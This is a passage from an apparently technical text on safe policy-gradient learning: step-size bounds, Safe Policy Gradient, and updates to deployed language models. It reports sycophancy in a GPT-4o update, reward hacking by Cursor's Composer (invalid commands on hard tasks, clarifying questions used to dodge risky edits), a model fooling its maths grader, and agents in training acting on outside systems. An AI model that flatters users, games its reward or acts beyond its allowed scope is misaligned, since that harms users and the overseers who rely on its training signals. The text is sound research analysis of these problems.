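The first term grows in proportion to the step size and the second with its square, so short steps are safe but long ones may not be. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 1/L, where it equals g²/(2L), and falls to zero at α = 2/L. With g = 2 and L = 200, a step size of 1/L moves the parameter by 0.01. At worst, the slope falls steadily from 2 to 0 over that distance, which still gives a gain of 0.01. With several parameters, g is the length of the gradient.

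A real plant can respond abruptly, for instance when a valve snaps shut, so it isn't obvious that J should be smooth. Papini and colleagues explain that a random policy evens out such jumps. A small change in the parameter changes the probability of each action only slightly, and J is an average over those actions. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a weighted sum of features, one valid constant is

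L = 2M²R / (σ²(1 − γ)²)

where M is the largest length of the feature vector, R is the largest reward in absolute value, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The learner has to know R in advance, but nothing else about how the plant behaves.

With M, R and σ all equal to 1, L is 200 for γ = 0.9 and 20,000 for γ = 0.99. Halving σ quadruples L, and L grows without limit as the policy's noise σ approaches zero, so this formula gives no guarantee for a deterministic controller. A result by Pirotta and colleagues covers deterministic policies, but it requires the plant to respond smoothly. An operator could make the safe step larger by making the policy more random, but random actions carry their own risks on a live system.

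### When no step is guaranteed to help

Suppose the learner has only an estimate ĝ of the slope, which is within ε of the true slope with high probability. If ĝ is 0.8 and ε is 1, the true slope may be −0.2, and a step uphill according to the estimate would lower performance. Whenever ε is at least as large as ĝ, the learner can guarantee that performance won't drop only by leaving the policy unchanged.

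If ĝ is larger than ε, the best step and the gain it guarantees are

α = (1/L) × (1 − ε/ĝ)

gain ≥ (ĝ − ε)² / (2L)

With ĝ = 2, ε = 1 and L = 200, the step is half as long as before and the guaranteed gain is 0.0025, a quarter of what it would be if the slope were known exactly.

A learner with a fixed batch size cannot follow this rule indefinitely, because the error does not shrink with the slope as the policy approaches a local optimum. Eventually ĝ falls below ε, and someone must decide whether to stop learning or collect more data. Starting with a very large batch would postpone that decision but waste runs early on, when the slope is steep and easy to estimate. Random variation in ĝ could also stop the learner too soon.

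### Improvement per trial run

More runs always make an update safer, so a rule that maximised the guaranteed gain of each update would require as much data as possible. But these data come from the current policy, which the update is expected to improve on, so every extra run before the update loses output. In 2017 Papini and colleagues therefore maximised the guaranteed gain divided by the number of runs N.

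Their version applies to policies with normally distributed noise and changes only one parameter per update, the one with the largest gradient component. Call the size of that component g. They assume that its error is at most d/√N with probability 1 − δ, where d depends on how noisy the runs are. The guaranteed gain is then

(g − ε)⁴ / (4c(g + ε)²), with ε = d/√N

The constant c plays a similar role to L. It depends on the reward, the discount factor, the noise and the range of possible actions. Dividing by N and maximising gives an error of about 0.28g, and therefore

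N ≈ 12.7 × d²/g²

α ≈ 0.158/c

The step size is constant. When the slope becomes harder to estimate, the learner collects more data.

Suppose the gradient estimate from a single run has a variance of 100 and δ is 0.05. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, gives d² = 100/0.05 = 2,000. The last column of the table is for a robot that completes one run a minute, day and night.

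| Largest gradient component g | Runs needed for one update | Time at one run a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 6,300 | 4.4 days |
| 1 | about 25,400 | 18 days |
| 0.5 | about 101,500 | 70 days |
| 0.1 | about 2,540,000 | 4.8 years |

Halving the slope g quadruples the number of runs an update needs and cuts its guaranteed gain to a quarter, so the guaranteed gain per run falls to a sixteenth. When g falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain per run falls by a factor of 256. Learning therefore uses most of its runs near the end, when little improvement remains.

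In the paper's main theorem, the guaranteed gain is at least 0.16g². Putting the batch size into the expression above gives 0.163g²/(4c), so the printed bound seems to be missing a factor of 1/(4c). The error doesn't affect the recommended step or batch size, but it overstates the guarantee. On the paper's own test task, c is about 9,750, so the correct gain is about 39,000 times smaller than the printed one. With g = 2, the robot would need to collect data for more than four days to guarantee a gain of about 0.00002.

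In 2022, Papini and colleagues pointed out another weakness in the guarantee. Its formula uses the estimated gradient, but it rests on a 2013 inequality that covers only steps along the true gradient. A real learner can step only along the estimate. Papini and colleagues describe their 2022 theorem as the first rigorous guarantee for steps of this kind.

### A tighter statistical bound

The batch size depends on d, which depends on the statistical bound the learner uses. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the variance, but it requires large batches when δ is small because d² grows with 1/δ. If the average of the estimates were normally distributed, d² in the example would be about 384 instead of 2,000, and every batch in the table would be about a fifth as large.

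Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of possible gradient estimates instead of their variance. Its d² grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but the range that can be proved in advance is extremely wide because it includes combinations of state, action and reward that never occur together. The empirical Bernstein inequality relies mainly on the variance observed in the data and less on the range. There is no simple formula for the best batch size under this inequality, so the learner has to search for one.

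Papini and colleagues compared the three on the task described earlier, where the action is θ times the state plus noise. Each learner started at θ = 0 and had 30 million runs. The score is the average performance over all those runs, so it includes performance lost during learning, as regret does. The results below all use G(PO)MDP and are averages over five repetitions.

| Statistical bound | δ | Average performance |
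|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.95 | −11.91 |
| Chebyshev | 0.05 | −11.84 |
| Chebyshev | 0.5 | −10.90 |
| Chebyshev | 0.95 | −10.61 |
| Bernstein | 0.95 | −10.22 |
| Hoeffding, range taken from the data | 0.95 | −9.86 |
| Bernstein, range taken from the data | 0.95 | −9.66 |

The two best results came from calculating the range from the largest and smallest gradient estimates seen so far, which is less rigorous because a more extreme value may still appear. The choice of gradient estimator also mattered with Chebyshev's inequality and δ = 0.95, where REINFORCE scored −11.33 and G(PO)MDP scored −10.61.

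A δ of 0.95 allows each update a 95% chance of breaking its guarantee. Yet on a task with one parameter, no update lowered expected performance, even with large values of δ. Papini and colleagues conclude that their bounds are far from tight and suggest setting δ high in practice. An operator who did this on a plant would be relying on the bounds being loose, not on the theorem.

(The scores are all above −13.21, which the paper gives as the best possible expected performance, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. Papini explains a similar mismatch in his thesis: the theoretical figure there assumes runs of unlimited length and no limits on the states and actions.)

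Thirty million runs would take the robot 57 years. A reviewer of the 2017 paper by Papini and colleagues called even the fastest of these learners "impractically slow" and pointed to an existing method that achieved high-confidence improvement with hundreds to thousands of runs. The reviewer also asked why the paper hadn't used Student's t-test, which assumes a normal distribution and needs far less data. After the authors replied that their contribution was theoretical and not a practical algorithm, the reviewer raised the paper's score.

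### Safe Policy Gradient

The 2022 algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), updates all the parameters at once and applies to what Papini and colleagues call *smoothing policies*, whose action probabilities change gradually with the parameters. A policy qualifies if three quantities stay below fixed limits in every state and for every parameter setting: the average size of the gradient of an action's log-probability, the average square of that size, and the average size of the gradient's rate of change. Two common types qualify if the features are bounded. One adds normally distributed noise of fixed size to a weighted sum of features. The other, the *softmax* policy, chooses among a finite number of actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with each action's score.

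SPG also maximises the guaranteed gain per run. The gain is proportional to (ĝ − ε)², and the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε², so the learner wants the largest value of

(ĝ − ε)² × ε²

which it reaches at ε = ĝ/2. The learner therefore collects runs until the possible error is half the length of the estimated gradient, and then takes a step of size 1/(2L). The guaranteed gain is ĝ²/(8L). With ĝ = 2 and L = 200, this is the 0.0025 calculated above. Cutting the error to a quarter of ĝ would take four times as many runs but raise the guaranteed gain only to 0.0056, or 2.25 times as much.

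The right batch size depends on the gradient estimate ĝ, which the learner can't compute until it has collected the batch. The 2017 method also has this problem. SPG gets around it by adding one run at a time, recalculating the gradient estimate and its possible error after each run, and stopping as soon as the error is small enough.

Checking after every run creates the same problem as repeatedly checking an A/B test, so SPG divides the update's failure probability δ among the checks and gives the check after run i a share of

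δ / (i(i + 1))

These shares add up to δ however many checks there are. The method needs an error bound that depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ, because otherwise the tiny shares given to later checks would require too much data. With δ = 0.05, a check after 10,000 runs needs almost five times as much data as a single planned check would. Checking only once every 100 runs reduces this factor to about three. The algorithm can divide a total failure probability among the updates in the same way. As long as the true gradient isn't zero, the expected number of runs in each batch is finite.

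Papini and colleagues compared SPG with their 2017 method on a similar one-parameter task, with a total failure probability of 5%. Performance rose steadily under both methods, and SPG learned faster. Most of SPG's batches were larger than the older method's, although its early ones were smaller. However, its steps were more than 100 times longer in most updates.

In another experiment, SPG used a step size of 1/L, the largest constant step that its batch rule allows. At that size the guaranteed gain is zero, so an update is only guaranteed not to make the policy worse. This version reached a good policy sooner, but the standard version ended up with a better one.

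### Letting performance fall a little

Much of the data goes into ruling out very small losses. Papini and colleagues therefore also describe a version in which the operator allows each update to lower performance by up to Δ. It uses a step size of 1/L and stops collecting data once

ε ≤ ĝ/2 + LΔ/ĝ

With L = 200 and ĝ = 0.5, a learner that tolerates no loss must reduce the error to 0.25. If it may lose 0.001, an error of 0.65 is enough, which takes about a seventh as many runs. That error is larger than the estimated gradient, so the learner may be moving in the wrong direction. The guarantee still holds because a step this short can't cause a loss of more than 0.001.

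A fixed Δ for every update would let small losses accumulate. The 2022 paper avoids this by recalculating Δ before each update from the distance between current performance and a floor. The floor can be a fraction λ of the baseline's performance or, in what the paper calls a *milestone constraint*, a fraction λ of the best performance so far. With λ = 1, the milestone constraint is the same as monotonic improvement. The learner can take risks while the policy is well above the floor, but when the policy reaches the floor, Δ drops to zero and the strict rule applies again. The learner also has to estimate current performance, so it cautiously uses a low estimate for the current policy and a high one for the best policy so far.

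Papini and colleagues tested milestone constraints on balancing a pole on a cart, with λ set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and a total failure probability of 20%. The learner gets a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, for up to 100 steps. Learning was faster with lower values of λ, and performance didn't fall below the floor in the run they illustrate. Plain G(PO)MDP, with the same step size and a fixed batch of 100 runs, had no guarantee, but its performance didn't oscillate noticeably.

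This was not a demanding test. With γ = 0.9, the best possible score is about 10, so a λ of 0.4 puts the floor at 4 or below. A policy that keeps the pole up for only five steps already scores 4.1. (The paper's description of its plot puts the floor for λ = 0.1 at 90% of the best performance so far, but its formula puts it at 10%. The formula fits the paper's statement that λ = 0 means no constraint.)

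### The gap between theory and practice

Papini gives clearer figures for how much data is needed in his thesis. He tested an earlier version of SPG on the same kind of one-parameter task. The algorithm used batches of around 10,000 runs and was still converging very slowly after ten million runs, which is 19 years of work for the robot. A "semi-safe" variant assumed that the error in the gradient estimate was normally distributed, as the reviewer had suggested for the 2017 method. It converged within ten million runs, and expected performance still never fell.

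He then tried a task with three state variables and three parameters. Plain G(PO)MDP with a step size of 1.3 made performance oscillate, and the semi-safe variant prevented this. But plain G(PO)MDP with a step size of 0.13 and batches of only 100 runs also improved steadily, and much faster than the semi-safe variant.

This is the most awkward result for the theory, because ordinary learning with a sensible step size was just as steady and needed far less data. It is of limited use to an operator, though, because the experiment showed that 0.13 was a safe step size only by trying it, and on a live system someone would have had to risk trying 1.3 as well. The guarantee replaces that trial and error with a calculation, but it requires a very large amount of data.

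Papini accepts that the gap may seem disappointing, since the goal was to make learning safe in the real world. He argues that guarantees of monotonic improvement should serve mainly as theoretical evidence that policy gradients are a sound approach, much as convergence proofs do in other areas of optimisation. Those proofs use similarly cautious step sizes, which practitioners rarely follow. He notes that SPG, unlike TRPO, can run exactly as its theorem requires. To make it faster, he would rather relax the safety requirement than approximate the algorithm, because the user can then decide how much safety to give up.

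Better proofs can also narrow the gap without reducing safety. Yuan and colleagues (2021) proved the formula for L used in this section, which gives a smaller value than the earlier formula by Papini and his co-authors. On the one-parameter task, the new formula reduces L from about 1,350 to 200, which makes the safe step almost seven times as long. With γ = 0.99, the step would be 64 times as long. This is probably one reason SPG was slower than the 2017 method in the thesis but faster in the 2022 paper, although the error bounds also changed between the two.

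Even the better constant is calculated for the worst possible plant, and Papini and colleagues expect such constants to make learning too cautious on most problems of interest. Their guarantee doesn't yet cover actor-critic methods, which are more common in practice and use a learned value function to reduce noise in the gradient. Extending it is difficult because errors in the value function can bias the gradient, and collecting more runs doesn't remove that bias.

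Calculating L is also largely impractical for neural network policies. The learner would need limits that hold in every state on how fast the network's output can change with its weights, and on how fast that rate can change. Papini and colleagues suggest that networks built from smooth functions may make this possible, but they leave the analysis to future work.

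## Updating language models that people are already using

ChatGPT and similar products run on neural networks far too large for anyone to calculate a safe step size this way. Companies update these models anyway, sometimes several times a day, while people are using them.

A language model writes its answers in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The reward usually comes only after the answer is complete. It may be a user's rating, the result of an automatic check, or the output of a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Engineers call training on people's preferences *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

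### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's tests.

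OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

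For example, suppose the main signal subtracts 3 points from a flattering answer's score, and each of two changes adds 2 points. Either change alone leaves a net penalty of 1 point, but the two together produce a net reward of 1 point, so training encourages flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later said this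 was the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Recovery was fast compared with that of a physical plant because OpenAI had kept an old version ready, but the company could not take back advice that people had already acted on.

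The update did all three kinds of harm. It replaced a version that OpenAI had reason to trust, it gave people worse answers while it was live, and its good test results hid that it was worse. Random noise is a poor explanation for those results, though. If users rate agreeable answers higher, a larger A/B test only measures that preference more precisely and makes the company more confident in the same mistake. A strict confidence bound on the ratings would not correct for the preference either.

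OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A rating given seconds after reading an answer can't reflect what happens when the user follows the advice. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B results are good. It accepts that its tests will still miss some problems.

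### Cursor's updates from live use

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains Tab on whether users accept its suggestions. (All the figures for Cursor here are the company's own.) In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

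0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor trains Tab by policy gradient, and the gradient estimate is unbiased only if the data come from the current policy. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new model to users to collect data for the next update. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but the shortage of data that makes formal guarantees so slow to obtain on a plant is much less of a problem here. Even so, Cursor's posts don't describe any formal guarantee.

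The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so users gained mainly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Before releasing the new version, it runs tests to make sure nothing has become significantly worse. Cursor trains on live use because a simulator can imitate a programmer's computer much better than it can imitate the programmer.

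In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

A test for significant regressions can miss small drops, which add up quickly when 100 updates take only three weeks.

Cursor also found *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Composer has to issue commands in a fixed format to read files or run programs, and Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid command. On a task that Composer would probably fail, a valid attempt was likely to earn a negative reward, while an invalid command earned no penalty, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures.

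In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop. Without a change, the rate of edits would have fallen sharply, but Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

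Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users have work to finish and will complain, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about broken commands, which annoy people immediately, but it is less convincing for sycophancy, since the users who tried the new GPT-4o liked it. These reports also arrive only after the faulty policy has been in use.

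### Clipping and the reference penalty

One common limit on updates in language model training is PPO's clipping, which engineers apply to each token, usually at about 20%.

Clipping compares the new model only with a recent one, so changes can add up. A token's probability can rise by 20% in each of 20 updates, going from 1% to 38%.

The other limit is a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. For each answer, the learner receives

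reward − β × log(π_new(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a large β strongly discourages drift, and a small one lets the model pursue reward more aggressively. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

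π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and flattery adds 0.3 to the reward. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy flatters 69% of the time. With β = 1, it flatters 13% of the time. But an improvement that also starts at 10% and adds 0.3 to the reward would reach only 13% too, because the penalty limits good and bad changes equally.

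*GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the penalty can't favour either one, so the reward alone determines which becomes more common.

The penalty also has drawbacks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that it can greatly reduce reward hacking but restricts what the model can learn. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) add that it slows training and may not improve the result. They note that some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, were trained without the penalty on tasks where simple rules can check the answers.

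### Small changes in long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an update makes each token in a 4,096-token answer 0.1% more likely, the whole answer becomes

1.001⁴⁰⁹⁶ ≈ 60

times as likely, although each token is far inside the clipping range.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out what length does to the classical guarantees. Let T be the number of tokens, and let m be the largest share of probability that the update moves from some tokens to others at any point in any answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted gain may be wrong by as much as

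2 × T × (T − 1) × m²

For T = 4,096 and m = 0.007, this is about 1,600, but no update can change the expected reward by more than 1. (Li and colleagues use a slightly larger m and get 1,677.)

The predicted gain can't exceed T × m, so this inequality can guarantee an improvement only if m is below 1/(2(T − 1)). For an answer of 4,096 tokens, that limit is about 0.00012.

Clipping permits far larger changes to likely tokens than to rare ones. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is about 0.81, just inside the usual limit of 0.8, even though the probability has fallen by 0.19. If an answer needs ten such tokens in a row, the chance of getting them all falls from 90% to 11%. Clipping is also too strict with rare tokens. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to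 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limit, although the probability has risen by less than 0.01.

Li and colleagues derive tighter inequalities. In their example, the possible error for 4,096 tokens falls from 839 to 4.1, or from the quoted 1,677 under the looser assumptions. They call the new guarantee non-vacuous, but an update would still need a predicted gain above 4.1 to qualify, and the true gain can't be more than 1. The example also assumes that the update moves only 5% of the probability between whole answers, which is enough to ensure that the expected reward can't fall by more than 0.05. An operator who could verify that 5% limit would have a useful bound on the loss, but no guarantee of a gain.

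Qi and colleagues also prove an inequality that uses the average change per token instead of the largest. Its penalty is always at least twice the predicted gain, so it too can bound how much an update reduces performance but can never guarantee an improvement.

### Training collapse

Language model training can also collapse for numerical reasons. Companies usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Some models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones they use. Li and colleagues describe how a token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The policy that produced the data therefore differs from the policy being trained, even before the first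 update.

Qi and colleagues tested how much a trust region matters under these conditions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve, so a stable method should end up solving nearly all of them. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even though each step was tiny. A method with clipping also collapsed when it measured changes from probabilities recalculated by the training program, rather than from the probabilities computed by the program that wrote the answers.

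To find the cause of the collapse, Qi and colleagues removed every limit except one, which blocked updates to low-scoring answers when a token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. This kept training stable, but a looser threshold of 0.8 did not. At most 0.5% of updates reached the 0.5 threshold. This is good evidence that a few extreme changes caused the collapse in this model, and an average over all tokens could easily hide them.

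Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces the ratio in PPO with an estimate of how much probability has moved. In five larger experiments by its developers, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, models learned faster with DPPO than with clipping, and training was stable. Training with the other methods often became unstable or collapsed.

Trust Region Masking, the method from Li and colleagues, leaves a whole answer out of the update if the divergence at any token is above a threshold. In tests on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, it kept training stable, whereas clipping made the instability worse. Its theorem requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model can reach, in which case the method has no answers to leave out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest monitoring the share of answers that pass, treating a share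 below 70% as a warning that the theorem doesn't apply.

Masking also discards long answers more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 breaks the limit, the method discards about 1% of 100-token answers and 34% of 4,096-token answers.

### Checking whether the last update helped

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual training methods never check whether an update made the model better. Its method, Policy Improvement Policy Optimization (PIPO), compares the average reward of each new batch with the average over recent batches, typically the last eight, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those earlier batch averages. PIPO reinforces the previous update if the result is positive and partly reverses it if the result is negative.

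Suppose recent batches averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the new batch averages 0.57. The new batch is 1.5 standard deviations below the recent average, so the result is −1.5. PIPO multiplies negative results by 0.1, so the correction has a strength of only 0.15. Full-strength corrections worked less well because they undid too much exploration.

Adding PIPO to PPO raised the average score on five maths tests from 44.0% to 45.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 47.1% to 48.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Gains with other training methods were mostly between 1 and 3 points. These gains are modest, and one test is so small that a single extra correct answer adds half a point to the overall average. But the gains were fairly consistent, and average scores also rose on coding and on tasks that require software tools.

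PIPO is a weaker safeguard than its name suggests. Its stated objective is the sum of the gains from all updates, which equals the final performance minus the initial performance. A model that goes from 60 to 40 and then to 80 therefore gets the same total as one that goes from 60 to 70 to 80. The drop to 40 makes no difference in a laboratory, but it matters to people who have to use the model at that point. Wang and colleagues say that PIPO doesn't guarantee improvement overall. A new policy also has to run before it can be evaluated, and the difference between two batches may just reflect easier or harder questions.

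### When the score rises and quality falls

Even a perfect guarantee of monotonic improvement would apply only to the reward the learner receives. For a language model, that reward is usually a *proxy reward*, a measured signal that stands in for what people want. Each update can raise the proxy while making the model worse for its users. Small steps may make the problem harder to notice, because there is no sudden drop in quality to alert anyone.

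This is the most serious objection to the whole approach, and experiments support it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a stronger one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that optimising the imperfect model's score too hard can eventually lower the stronger model's score. The same happened when they left the model unchanged and picked the highest-scoring of several answers. Every answer in that case came from the original model, so starting from a trusted policy isn't enough by itself.

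A faster training method can therefore be a mixed blessing. In two RLHF experiments by Qi and colleagues, DPPO reached higher reward-model scores than clipping, and reached them sooner. That is good for users only while the reward model remains a good guide. (Qi and colleagues also report strong results on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0.)

### Does staying close to a trusted policy help?

One reply is that a proxy usually works well for ordinary behaviour and fails in unusual situations, so a policy that stays close to a trusted one should be safe. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this as a theorem in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume the proxy and the true reward have correlation r in the situations the trusted policy encounters. They define reward hacking as any case where optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the trusted policy earned.

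In one simulation, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers and is rewarded for raising average speed. This is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two normally go together. But the program learned to block a motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

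true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

It measures both gains in standard deviations of the rewards under the trusted policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each combination of state and action. It grows very quickly when the new policy makes rare situations common. Raising the share of one situation from 1% to 10% gives a χ² of about 0.8, and raising it to 50% gives about 24.

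With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.8 and a χ² of 0.8 guarantee a true gain of about 0.3. A proxy gain of 2 with a χ² of 24 guarantees only that the true reward won't fall by more than about 1.2, so the policy with the much higher proxy score may be worse than the one it replaced. An operator also has to know r, and for that people have to judge the true quality of a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour.

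Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulation. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
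| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did great damage in every task. Every penalty in the table prevented most or all of that damage, which supports the reply. However, the gains over the trusted policy were sometimes small. The chatbot gained about 0.5 with either penalty and lost more than 7 without one. The results also somewhat overstate what an operator could achieve, because finding the best penalty strength requires the true reward, which an operator doesn't have. For the chatbot, even the "true" reward was only a larger reward model.

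The insulin task shows why it matters whether a penalty compares actions or states. The proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the program learned to give slightly smaller doses. Each dose was close to the trusted policy's, but over time the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions barely captures this change, whereas a penalty on states measures it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

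For a chatbot that answers a single question, the two kinds of penalty are the same, because the model doesn't choose the question and can change only its answer. Even a penalty on states offers little protection against a fault that is already common in the trusted reference model. If that model flatters people in one answer out of ten, much more frequent flattery is still fairly close to its normal behaviour.

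Ackermann and colleagues propose dropping the reference penalty and penalising steep gradients instead. They argue that a small change to an answer shouldn't greatly change its true quality, so a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error. In one experiment, a small model learned to fool the model marking its maths answers. The gradient grew sharply as this happened, and the new penalty prevented it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only sharp peaks. If a reward model scores all flattering answers slightly higher, there may be no peak to detect.

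The insulin problem is relevant to language-model agents such as Composer, because their commands change the files and systems they encounter next. A series of ordinary-looking commands can lead to a state that the reference model would almost never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on actions and penalties on states to diverge as training moves to long conversations and tool use. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was still training acted on outside systems, and the company paused training.
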